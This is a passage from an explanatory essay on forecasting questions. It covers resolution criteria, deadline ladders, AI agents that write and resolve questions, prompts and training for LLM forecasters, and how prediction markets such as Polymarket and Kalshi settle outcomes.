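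If the source fails, the criteria can name a replacement, extend the wait or annul the question. A replacement allows the question to be resolved but may measure something different, as the daily and hourly temperature reports did in New York. The writer must also decide whether to use the first published figure or a revised one. Using the first figure settles the question early and permanently. A revised figure is usually closer to the truth, but it may arrive after forecasters have been paid or scored, and economic statistics can go on changing for years. If the criteria don't specify which figure counts, forecasters will dispute the resolution when the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

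Exceptions exclude cases that meet the definition but that the question was not meant to cover. In a FutureSearch example about a US law on self-driving vehicles, executive orders, agency rules and state laws do not count. Without the right exception, a question can resolve Yes in a way nobody intended. *Best practices for question writing* adapts a question from a real tournament about whether an incident in the politically contested South China Sea would cause loss of life. A warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have resolved it Yes. But each exception makes the rule longer, and forecasters who skim it will miss some. Metaculus advises removing any complicating detail that does not make the question more insightful.

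Finally, the writer must say what happens if the resolver finds nothing. The usual default is No, which works for events that would make headlines. Bosse and colleagues give the example of a US attack on Greenland. The default works badly for events that few people would report, such as the US Treasury adding five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because an empty search is weak evidence that the event did not happen. Annulling the question whenever proof is missing would remove mostly true Noes, since events that happen leave more traces than events that do not, and would therefore raise the share of Yes among the remaining questions. If a complete register exists, it is better to name it, because an event's absence from a complete list is evidence that it did not happen.

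### Precision and fidelity

In July 2006 the betting exchange Tradesports had a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by the end of the month. North Korea launched several missiles, but the contract required the US Department of Defense to confirm that one had left North Korean airspace. The department declined to confirm this, so Tradesports resolved the contract to No. The wording was precise, but most people would have answered Yes to the headline question.

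Precision can be worth this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loose rule has a 3% chance of giving a different answer from the headline and a 12% chance that the resolver misapplies it. By the inequality in the first section, the probability of a recorded Yes may differ from that of the headline event by up to 15 percentage points. A tighter rule, with chances of 8% and 2%, lowers this limit to 10 points. An even narrower rule, with 14% and 1%, raises it back to 15. Tightening a rule lowers the limit only if it reduces the chance of resolver error by more than it increases the chance of a mismatch with the headline.

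Forecasters disagree about where that point lies. Those who favour tight wording argue that a vague question asks people to predict how the resolver will rule. If a market depends on whether some action counts as an "attack", a trader can profit more from reading the resolver's old posts than from studying the conflict. Others reply that long criteria discourage people from asking or answering questions, and that traders who have read a long rule can still lose money on a detail they thought irrelevant. A popular compromise is to follow the writer's intention only when the wording is ambiguous. This helps, but people, especially those who have already bet on the question, also disagree about whether the wording is clear.

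Tetlock (2015) describes a conflict between rigor and relevance in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable or whether China is becoming more aggressive, but neither question would pass the clairvoyant test. A question about Spanish bond yields would pass, but policymakers would learn little about the eurozone from the answer. Tetlock proposes asking many small questions that each bear on the large one. For China, these might cover clashes over disputed islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending.

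At the same seminar, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such events may not add up to aggression, since each could have its own local cause. Tetlock agreed that the events prove nothing by themselves but said they shift the probabilities. The size of the shift depends on which questions are chosen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another. Nobody can yet measure a correlation with an outcome decades away, so estimates of it rest on expert opinion. They also suggest having skilled forecasters predict one another's answers to questions that cannot resolve for many years. This gives quick feedback, but a forecaster can score well by making the same mistake as everyone else.

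Even a clear and relevant question may depend on something dull. *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about when an AI system would play the video game Angry Birds better than humans. A forecaster found little interest in the annual competition, so the answer depended mainly on whether anybody would try. To learn how difficult the game is, a writer could make the question conditional on a minimum number of serious entries. For sales forecasts, Staël von Holstein and Matheson similarly advise asking for one probability if a competitor launches a rival product and another if it does not.

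Careful wording does not help if forecasters answer a different question. Tetlock recalls a question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters treated it as a question about whether Israel had killed Arafat and confidently answered No. The teams did find evidence of polonium. Better forecasters had noticed that the polonium could have got there in several ways.

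### The deadline is part of the event

Moving the end of the time window can change a probability as much as redefining the event, so the end date deserves more attention than it usually gets. On 21 February 2026, Polymarket had contracts on whether the US would strike Iran by various dates. The price was 0.20 for 28 February, 0.63 for 31 March and 0.75 for 31 December. The strike came on 28 February, so all three resolved to Yes. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls a group of contracts on the same event with different deadlines a deadline ladder.

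The prices implied a 20% chance of a strike by 28 February and a 75% chance of one during the year, so a trader who bought at 0.20 and one who bought at 0.75 may have held the same view of American policy. They also implied that if a strike did happen during the year, the chance of its coming by 28 February was 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. To estimate probabilities between two deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that an event that has not yet happened has the same chance of happening each day. This method gives a probability of about 33% for 7 March, 13 points higher than for 28 February, a week earlier.

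The log score makes it possible to separate these two judgments. Let π be the probability that the event happens by the last deadline, and let g be the probability, given that it happens, that it falls in the interval where it did. The ladder gave that interval a probability of π × g, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log₂(π × g) = log₂ π + log₂ g

The first term scores whether the event happens and the second scores when. If the event does not happen, the first term becomes log₂(1 − π) and the second is zero. The logarithms are to base 2, so the unit is the bit, and doubling the probability given to what happened gains one bit. With only the three deadlines above, the possible scores on 21 February were:

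| Outcome | Probability | Whether | When | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike by 28 February | 0.20 | −0.415 | −1.907 | −2.322 |
| Strike in March | 0.43 | −0.415 | −0.803 | −1.218 |
| Strike from April to December | 0.12 | −0.415 | −2.644 | −3.059 |
| No strike by 31 December | 0.25 | −2.000 | 0 | −2.000 |

The first row is what happened, and most of the penalty there is for timing.

Fan and colleagues applied this split to 282 ladders about geopolitical conflicts. They scored each ladder on every day for which it had enough recent prices, 12,573 times in all. For the "whether" part, they compared prices with the base rate of similar ladders, and prices did better by 0.25 bits on average. For the "when" part, they compared prices with a forecast that kept the market's own π but spread it over the remaining days with a constant daily chance. Here prices did better by only 0.04 bits, so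 about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing.

That fraction is pulled down by the two thirds of daily scores for which the event never happened, because the timing score is then zero by definition. On the remaining third, the timing gain was 0.11 bits, which is still small. The estimate is also uncertain because the ladders come from only 45 underlying conflicts. The 0.04 bits correspond to a 9% reduction in the timing penalty, with an interval from −7% to 26%, so the prices may have contained no timing information beyond an even spread.

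The deadline has a much clearer effect on individual prices. Among contracts that resolved to Yes, the median price one day before the first report of the event was 0.10 for those that expired within a day after the event and 0.78 for those that had at least 90 days left. The nearer the deadline, the more a question tests whether forecasters can time an event rather than whether they expect it at all.

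Readers can also mistake one deadline for another. Suppose someone wants to know whether an event will happen within seven days and looks at the first contract that expires after that. Its price includes the chance that the event happens after the seven days but before the contract expires. Fan and colleagues counted any price of at least 0.5 as a warning. Only 24% of the warnings from such contracts were right, compared with 45% when they calculated the seven-day probability from the whole ladder of contracts with different deadlines. The ladder method gave fewer warnings and caught only 19% of the events, compared with 44% for the single contracts, but its Brier score was much better (0.033 compared with 0.062).

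### AI agents as question writers

These choices take time, which is a reason to automate them. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,000 news articles and 500 rationales for company revenue forecasts. An AI agent read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven draft questions. Earlier versions without search produced questions such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025, when it had already been moved to 2026. A second agent then turned each of the 14,073 drafts into a full question with definitions, background and resolution criteria.

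Three more agents checked every question. The first judged whether research and good judgment would improve a forecast. The second looked for ambiguity, including undefined terms, missing time zones, unclear cutoffs and technicalities that could produce an answer against the spirit of the question. It also estimated whether ten people reading the source would agree on the outcome. The third judged whether an AI agent could resolve the question, and had to open the named source to see whether the relevant figure was there. Only questions with the top rating on all three checks were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

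The second-stage agent was instructed to put precision and quality ahead of fidelity to the draft, though fidelity was still desirable. It was also told to change numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. No later check compared the finished question with the draft. This approach is reasonable for a benchmark, since nobody needed an answer to the draft question. It would be less suitable for a company asking about its own sales target, because the company could receive a forecast for a different target.

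Expert forecasters rated 149 of the finished questions. They accepted 112 and rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Another problem appeared only when the questions resolved. Many were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and nearly all of these resolved to No. The agents had chosen real plans and written clear criteria, but they had set deadlines that were too short for bodies such as the European Union.

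Of the 100 questions an expert checked by hand, three needed annulment, including the two the resolver missed. Bosse and colleagues started by assuming that every annulment rate was equally likely, which gives an estimate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, where people write the questions.

The comparison is encouraging but weak. The interval includes 8%, and the AI-written questions all resolved within about three months. Metaculus also accepts questions about events more than ten years away, which leaves far more time for their sources to disappear. Annulment is also a poor measure of ambiguity. In all three cases the required data were unavailable, once because of a US government shutdown and twice because the named source did not publish them. A resolver who sees only one reading of an ambiguous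 question can still resolve it as Yes or No. Bosse and colleagues conclude that about 96% of their questions are verifiable and unambiguous, but the annulment rate is evidence only that they are verifiable. The experts' 8% is better evidence about ambiguity.

### Rewriting a question about a product release

In this invented example, a company called Larch sells an AI model called Larch 3 and has promised a new one. In December 2026, somebody asks, "Will Larch release Larch 4 soon?" A forecaster has the following beliefs about the new model, whatever it ends up being called.

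| Event | By 31 January | By 31 March | By 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch announces the model | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Selected customers can use it | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| The US public can buy access | 25% | 60% | 85% |
| The UK public can buy access | 15% | 48% | 78% |

The forecaster's answer to the original question could range from 15% to 95%, depending on what "release" and "soon" mean. The next table adds one choice at a time.

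| Wording so far | Probability |
|---|---|
| Larch releases the model "soon" | 15% to 95% |
| Larch releases it by 31 March 2027 | 48% to 85% |
| The public can buy access by then | 48% to 60% |
| The US public can buy access | 60% |
| The model must have the name "Larch 4" | 52% |
| Any model that Larch calls the successor to Larch 3 also counts | 65% |
| Minor updates to Larch 3 do not count | 60% |
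| Larch's release notes are the only accepted source | 58% |
| Reports by two national news organisations also count | 60% |

Requiring the name lowers the probability by 8 points, because the forecaster thinks the company may choose another one. Accepting any "successor" restores those 8 points and adds 5 more, for the chance that Larch has only a minor update ready by March and markets it as the successor. An exception for minor updates removes the extra 5. Relying on the release notes alone lowers the probability by 2 points, because the notes might not mention a launch in time, and the fallback restores those 2 points. The remaining choices hardly matter here. Ending the window at midnight UTC closes it at 5 p.m. in California, which lowers the probability by less than a point. A default of No is safe because a company that wants customers will not keep the launch secret.

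The finished criteria could read: "This question resolves to Yes if, between 10 December 2026 and 31 March 2027 (UTC), any adult in the United States can buy access, without an invitation or a waiting list, to Larch 4 or another model that Larch describes as the successor to Larch 3. Updates to Larch 3 do not count. The source is Larch's release notes or, if they do not settle the matter, reports by two national news organisations. If neither shows a qualifying release by 7 April 2027, the question resolves to No. Later withdrawal of the model does not change the answer."

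The old headline no longer matches the criteria. A reader who counts access for selected customers as a release would give the headline 75%, 15 points above the probability under the criteria. Loosening the criteria would bring back the ambiguity, so the writer should change the headline to "Will the US public be able to buy Larch's next AI model by 31 March 2027?"

The writer could also add the same question for 31 January and 30 June, with probabilities of 25% and 85%. If selected customers get the model on 20 March and the public gets it on 9 April, the March question resolves to No and the June one to Yes. Someone who saw only the March question would conclude that the forecaster had been wrong about the release, when the public release came nine days after the deadline.

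## Giving the criteria to the model in prompts and training

Resolution criteria can improve a forecast only if the forecaster reads them. People on Metaculus or Polymarket can scroll down to the rules, but an AI model in a test has only what the researcher puts in the prompt.

### Three prompts and three targets

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Will Larch release Larch 4 by 31 March 2027?" and scores the answer under the criteria at the end of the previous section. If the prompt contains only the headline, the model has to forecast H, the headline event. With the beliefs in the previous section, it should answer 75% if it counts access for selected customers as a release. If the prompt includes the criteria, the model should forecast C and answer 60%. If the prompt also includes the fine print and the resolver's name and past decisions, the model could forecast R. It might then answer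 63% if this resolver tends to overlook short waiting lists.

The researcher scores every answer against the same recorded outcome. If the right probability for that outcome is 63%, answering 75% adds 0.0144 to the expected Brier score and answering 60% adds 0.0009. The larger penalty looks like poor forecasting, although 75% was a sensible answer to the question the model saw. Unless the researcher publishes the prompt, readers can't tell whether the model forecast poorly or saw a differently worded question.

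A model may also guess the missing rule from how forecasting questions usually work. If it assigns a 50% probability that the hidden criteria count selected customers, it should answer 67.5%, halfway between 75% and 60%. Its score then depends partly on how well it guesses rules.

Real headlines and criteria can differ just as much. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) show a stored Metaculus question that asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", with criteria that accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. They gave models both texts, but a model that saw only the headline would have left out landings during 2030, which the criteria count.

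### Prompts in recent evaluations

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the clearest instruction in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They ask OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the probability of Yes under the question and the criteria, and add that the criteria override the question if the two conflict, which makes C the target.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) also aim at C. They give models the question, the criteria and a forecast date, and the first step in their instructions is to "pin down what resolves the question". They warn that a forecast of the wrong quantity "scores zero however sound the reasoning". The warning is useful but exaggerated, because using LaGuardia's probability for Central Park added only about 0.03 to the expected Brier score.

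In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ask the model how the question "will resolve", which is R, but their instructions include nothing about the resolver. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gives the model the title, criteria, background and fine print, but ends the prompt with a reminder to answer the title. Taken literally, that reminder directs the model back to H.

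One of Lu's sample questions shows why this could matter. By its title, the question is whether the US Department of Agriculture's recall of some liquid egg products will be closed before 1 October 2024. Under the criteria, the answer is Yes if the department's web page shows "Closed" when Metaculus opens it after 30 September, so a recall that closed on the morning of 1 October, before Metaculus looked, would have counted. OpenAI's o3 gave 80%, with an allowance for slow paperwork at the agency, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave 30%, on the grounds that regulators would be cautious. The recorded answer was Yes. Neither model's response discussed when Metaculus would open the page.

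Forecast-Dojo takes its outcomes from a different source than its criteria. Ye and colleagues replay each of 1,568 finished Polymarket events as a series of dated steps. At each step, a model can search an archive of 18.8 million news articles for those published up to that date. The outcome is Yes if the market's final price was at least 99 cents and No if it was at most 1 cent. The score therefore depends on how Polymarket settled the question, but the general instructions do not mention Polymarket.

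Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 of these events. Access to research tools improved every model's Brier score, but none did as well as the market's prices on the same dates. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546 against the market's 0.498. These scores add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2, and giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. Ye and colleagues point out that traders may have had information from outside the archive. Some of it could have been about how Polymarket had settled similar questions, which would help with R even if it was no help in predicting the event.

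### A test of whether the criteria matter

A capable model will probably use the criteria whichever of these instructions it gets. But no one seems to have published an experiment that removes or alters the criteria and measures how the forecasts or their scores change.

The closest experiment to removing the criteria from a prompt removed news articles instead. For *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers deleted one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and compared the new probability with the old one, averaging three answers per prompt. They checked whether the shift exceeded the ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt. Across 1,303 deletions, the change in probability was only weakly related to the change in the model's written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). A model's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to whether it used the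 criteria.

The same method would work for criteria. A researcher could give one model the same articles with only the headline, with the headline and criteria, and with the fine print and the resolver's record added. Another version could change one detail, such as the deadline, so that the probability should move in a known direction. The rest of the wording would have to stay fixed, because wording alone can have a large effect on forecasts. When Lu asked models to write a film scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event afterwards, o3's Brier score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 with the same articles.

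People who do not know the outcomes should first pick out the questions whose headline and criteria differ, since adding the criteria will make little difference to the others. Even then, scores would be a noisy measure. Suppose the criteria move a forecast from 60% to the correct 50%. The Brier score improves by 0.11 if the answer is No and worsens by 0.09 if it is Yes, for an average gain of 0.01. It would take about 400 such questions before that gain reached twice its standard error. If only one question in ten has a gap this large, the researcher would need to start with 4,000. The researcher could detect the change in the probabilities much sooner, without waiting for outcomes.

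### Consistency between narrow and broad criteria

Consistency checks use this advantage. The tester asks a model several logically related questions separately and checks whether the probabilities fit together. Paleka and colleagues test ten rules. For example, an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. The rule most relevant to criteria is that if P implies Q, then

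P(P) ≤ P(Q)

Suppose one question requires Larch to sell the US public a model called Larch 4 by 31 March, and another also accepts a successor with a different name. Any outcome that meets the narrow criteria also meets the broad ones. If a model gives the narrow question 70% and the broad one 58%, a trader can sell the model a $1 contract on the narrow event for 70 cents and buy one from it on the broad event for 58 cents.

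| What Larch sells by 31 March | Profit on narrow contract | Profit on broad contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model called Larch 4 | −30¢ | +42¢ | +12¢ |
| Only a successor with another name | +70¢ | +42¢ | +112¢ |
| Neither | +70¢ | −58¢ | +12¢ |

The trader makes at least 12 cents whatever happens. With fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose prices move as the trader buys and sells, and measure the largest profit the trader can guarantee. They count forecasts as failing when that profit reaches 0.01, which is about what the trader could guarantee if a forecaster gave 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The Larch forecasts fail, with a guaranteed profit of 0.016.

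OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the narrow-and-broad rule in 27% of cases built from forecasting-platform questions and 18% of those built from news articles. It did worse when only the wording changed, failing in 56% and 53% of cases, respectively. Such a model could easily change its forecast when someone rewords the criteria without changing their meaning.

Models that were more consistent overall tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. For the narrow-and-broad rule alone, the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.52. Paleka and colleagues tested few models and note that stronger ones may be better at both consistency and forecasting. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

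Passing consistency checks also doesn't show that a model is forecasting the right target. A model that ignores the criteria and reads only the headline will give the narrow and broad Larch questions the same probability, which the rule allows. A model that always uses LaGuardia's temperatures for Central Park can also pass every check. Probabilities that fail a check may even be correct if the target is R and the questions have different resolvers, since a lenient resolver might record Yes for the narrow event more often than a strict one does for the broad event.

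Correcting an inconsistency requires knowing which forecast is wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, it replaces a correct first forecast with a wrong one. They trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them. This cut violations among nested questions by 83% and improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. When they withheld the reasoning from their own model, the score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the improvement came from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from consistency alone.

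### Training on recorded outcomes

Researchers can also use a proper score as a reward in training. Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B this way on 7,076 questions about news events. For each question, the model wrote eight answers from the same information, and the researchers scored each answer against the recorded outcome. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The difference between an answer's score and the group's average is called its advantage.

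As a simplified example of what the model learns, suppose a certain kind of sanctions listing happens in 30% of cases. The resolver misses a third of these listings and records No, so it records Yes in only 20% of cases. The model gives two answers, 15% and 25%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

| Recorded outcome | Share of cases | Advantage of answering 15% | Advantage of answering 25% |
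|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| No | 80% | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

The two advantages balance, so training leaves the model forecasting around 20% for an event that happens 30% of the time. If the same resolver also decides the test questions, the model will look perfectly calibrated. Random errors in both directions instead reward hedging.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls outcomes "noisy" for another reason: even a perfect forecaster cannot know who will win an election. Over many questions, outcomes still average out to the true probability, so this noise doesn't bias the training target. Adding questions doesn't remove the bias caused by a resolver's habits.

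The balance in the table also depends on how the researcher calculates the advantage. A common training method, GRPO, divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every figure in the table then becomes +1 or −1, and the average advantage of answering 15% rises from 0 to 0.6. Training would push the model's answer below 20% and towards zero. This may help explain why standard GRPO drove models to extreme overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). In that paper, Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the incentives of the scoring rules.

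They trained the model separately with each of five proper scores: log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score is a smooth alternative to the log and Brier scores. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives more weight to errors near 50%. The table gives the results on 965 new questions. Its calibration error is the calibration term from the first section without the squaring.

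| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rewards helped. Always answering 28.5%, the share of Yes answers in the test set, would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The log and Brier rewards led to similar accuracy, with average Brier scores of 0.165 and 0.166 over three repeated runs. The log reward gave better calibration, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier reward.

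The study is much less informative about errors in the outcomes. An external resolver determined the outcomes from later news without seeing the forecasts, and Turtel and colleagues excluded questions that it could not resolve unambiguously. But they give no error rate for the remaining questions. They also used the same procedure for the training and test questions, so any of the resolver's tendencies that the model learned would have improved its test score.

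Their analysis of the gains is consistent with this. The trained models gave more low probabilities than the original, and the largest estimated gain for each of them came from reducing bias, meaning forecasts that were too high or too low on average. Only 27% of the training questions resolved to Yes, so a good forecaster should have learned to give lower probabilities, but it would also have learned this if the resolver missed events. To separate the two explanations, people could check a sample of the test outcomes by hand and rescore the original and trained models. If the gain shrank on the corrected outcomes, part of it came from predicting the resolver's errors.

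Research on other tasks suggests that forecasting may be especially vulnerable to wrongly recorded outcomes. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), a wrong label is reinforced only if the model sometimes produces the matching wrong answer. A model may never produce a particular wrong answer to a maths problem, but on a Yes/No question some of its eight probabilities will almost always be closer to the wrong outcome than others, and training will favour those. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training a model on forecasts made at several dates before an event resolves and scoring them all against the same outcome, so one error can affect several forecasts.

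Models can also learn from transcripts instead of rewards. Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger model's research and forecasts on Forecast-Dojo questions. The small model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, which is still only slightly better than giving every answer the same probability. A model trained this way can learn the larger model's misreadings of the criteria along with its research skills.

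### When the resolver is the right target

Traders and entrants in forecasting tournaments should want a forecast of R, since the record decides their payment or score. A health agency preparing for a measles outbreak instead needs to know how many people will fall ill, including patients whose cases enter the official count too late to affect the question's resolution. A company that buys a contract as insurance needs both probabilities, since it could suffer the loss and still not get paid.

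A prompt can ask for the parts separately. Let a be the chance that the resolver records Yes if the criteria are met, and b the chance that it does so if they are not. Then

P(R) = a × P(C) + b × (1 − P(C))

For the sanctions listings, a is 2/3, b is 0 and P(C) is 30%, so P(R) is 20%. The trader can use the 20%. An exporter worried about sanctions can use the 30% if the criteria describe the listings that would hurt its business.

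If a model trained on recorded outcomes reports only the 20%, the exporter can divide by 2/3 to recover the 30%, but only after checking the resolver's past decisions on similar questions. A resolver that misses a third of obscure sanctions listings would be very unlikely to miss a US attack on Greenland, so the same correction would raise the forecast of an attack by half for no good reason.

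## Deciding what happened

The exporter's correction requires an estimate of how often the resolver is wrong, and that rate depends on who or what the resolver is. Some markets settle automatically from a data feed. On others, the platform's staff decide the outcome or the owners of a digital token vote on it. Researchers who need thousands of recorded outcomes have begun to use AI agents to resolve questions.

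### Data feeds

Polymarket runs short-term markets on whether a price, such as Bitcoin's, will go up or down. Chainlink, a network that supplies data to blockchain contracts, provides the price as an average over a set window. The market resolves to Up if the average at the end is at least as high as the average at the start. Polymarket notes that the same observations always give the same result. Nobody has to propose or dispute an answer, so settling another market takes almost no extra work.

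A data feed can settle a question only if the criteria require nothing more than comparing numbers, and its source may publish late or never. Kalshi's terms for some data contracts let the exchange postpone expiry if the figures are late, or bring it forward if the source announces that it won't publish any. For sports, Kalshi ranks its sources, with the competition's governing body at the top and broadcasters and news agencies further down, but someone still has to decide whether the first source has failed.

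### Staff and committees

According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, Kalshi employees have the final say on how ordinary markets resolve, a committee of the board can rule on unclear ones, and traders have no independent body to appeal to. Metaculus also decides resolutions at its sole discretion, and the people who write its questions have no authority to resolve them.

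Staff can interpret awkward wording and notice a faulty source, but they are slow. The expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues spent up to 55 minutes on a question and averaged 13. At that average, checking all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

Staff also make mistakes. Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* describes how Kalshi incorrectly settled some markets on football teams' wins, then paid the winners in full after a complaint went viral. Traders had reason to complain because they had money at stake. An error in a research dataset can easily go unnoticed, since nobody loses money from it.

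Sometimes a committee records neither Yes nor No. Kalshi can settle a market at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports a March 2026 rule change that also lets the committee set a fair value when a contract's subject dies. Traders might then receive 37 cents per contract, but a researcher has no outcome to score forecasts against and should treat the question as annulled.

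### Proposal, challenge and vote

For most of its markets, Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain protocol that accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. The procedure has up to five steps:

1. A proposer submits an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
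3. After a dispute, a second proposal starts another two-hour window.
4. If somebody disputes that proposal too, the question goes to the owners of UMA's token, who have 24 to 48 hours to debate it online.
5. The owners vote. They have 24 hours to submit votes in a scrambled form that others cannot read, and another 24 hours to reveal them. A vote counts in proportion to the tokens its owner has staked, or locked into the system.

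Polymarket says resolving a question takes about two hours in total if there is no dispute and four to six days if there is a vote. It may also publish clarifications of the rules after trading begins, as long as they don't change the question's fundamental intent.

Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals to addresses on a whitelist. The statement on its help page that anyone can propose is therefore no longer true of every market. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. A change in the mix of markets between the two months may explain part of the fall.

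The bond gives proposers a strong reason to be careful. Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* puts the usual reward at $5. If somebody successfully disputes every wrong proposal, a proposer who is right with probability p breaks even when

5p = 750(1 − p)

which gives p = 99.3%. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that members of the initial whitelist had been right 99.7% of the time over the previous three months and other proposers 85.8%. On these assumptions the first group would earn about $2.70 per proposal and the second would lose about $102.

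But a wrong proposal that nobody disputes still earns the $5, and nobody can challenge it later, so the procedure depends on someone checking within two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* makes this point when it introduces a baseball market that resolved incorrectly. The accuracy figures may also be too high if they count undisputed mistakes as accurate.

A different weakness of token votes is that they reward voters for siding with the majority, even when it is wrong. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty, which the winning side shares in proportion to stake. UMA relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The truth is the obvious candidate when the question is who won a match, but if the wording is ambiguous, voters may do better by guessing what the largest token holders will choose. UMA states that the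 correct vote is whatever "the consensus of voters chose". UMA's *DVM 2.0* adds two quorums, one of them a minimum number of tokens that must take part, and moves a vote that misses them to the next round. These guard against a vote by a handful of people but not against a mistaken majority.

Bribery could produce such a majority. UMA's *Known Issues* explains that the system is secure only if corrupting a vote costs more than it earns, and that bribing token holders might be much cheaper than buying their tokens. It cites an attack described by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Suppose voters on the winning side earn 10 tokens, and a briber promises 11 tokens to anyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the true answer wins. A vote for the false answer earns 10 tokens if the false answer wins and 11 if the true answer wins, compared with 0 and 10 for a vote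 for the true answer. Every voter earns more by voting falsely, so the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. In practice, voters might not trust the briber, and they could lose more from a fall in the token's value than they gain. Even so, the risk of manipulation is the subject of a lawsuit against Polymarket, reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026).

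### AI agents as resolvers

Bosse and colleagues gave each of their 1,499 questions to three Gemini 3 Pro agents, one of which had a different prompt. If the three disagreed, a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. The prompt told agents to interpret the criteria very literally and to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. It also required them to list every search and identify the weakest step in their reasoning, which makes mistakes easier for a person to find.

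The three agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. The two with identical prompts gave different answers to 70 of these. When two of the three agreed, the tiebreaker sided with them 74% of the time. The tiebreaker produced all five annulments. The Gemini agents would have annulled nothing on their own, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

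From the four errors in the expert's sample of 100 (two wrong answers and two missed annulments), Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. (A later section works out what a 5% error rate does to forecasters' scores.)

### The difficulty of proving a No

To resolve a question to Yes, an agent usually needs one reliable document that reports the event. To resolve it to No, the agent needs grounds for thinking that it would have found such a document if the event had happened. Let p be the probability of the event before the search, and s the probability that the search finds it if it happened. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that it happened anyway is

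p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

For a US attack on Greenland, s is almost 1, so the result is close to zero. For the sanctions listings in the previous section, p was 30% and the resolver missed a third of them, so s is 2/3. The result is 12.5%, so one in eight of this resolver's Noes would be wrong.

Bosse and colleagues report that the Gemini agents got the real question about Venezuela-related sanctions wrong in this way. An official list exists, but using it means interacting with a database. Most of the agents they had tried, which dated from 2025 and early 2026, had trouble with search forms, pages that load more content after a click, and long PDFs. Newer agents may well cope better. Better tools will help less where no register exists. For example, another of their questions was whether the EU or Italy would finance or invite bids for an extension of the Blue-Raman project to East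 Africa. Few news outlets would report this.

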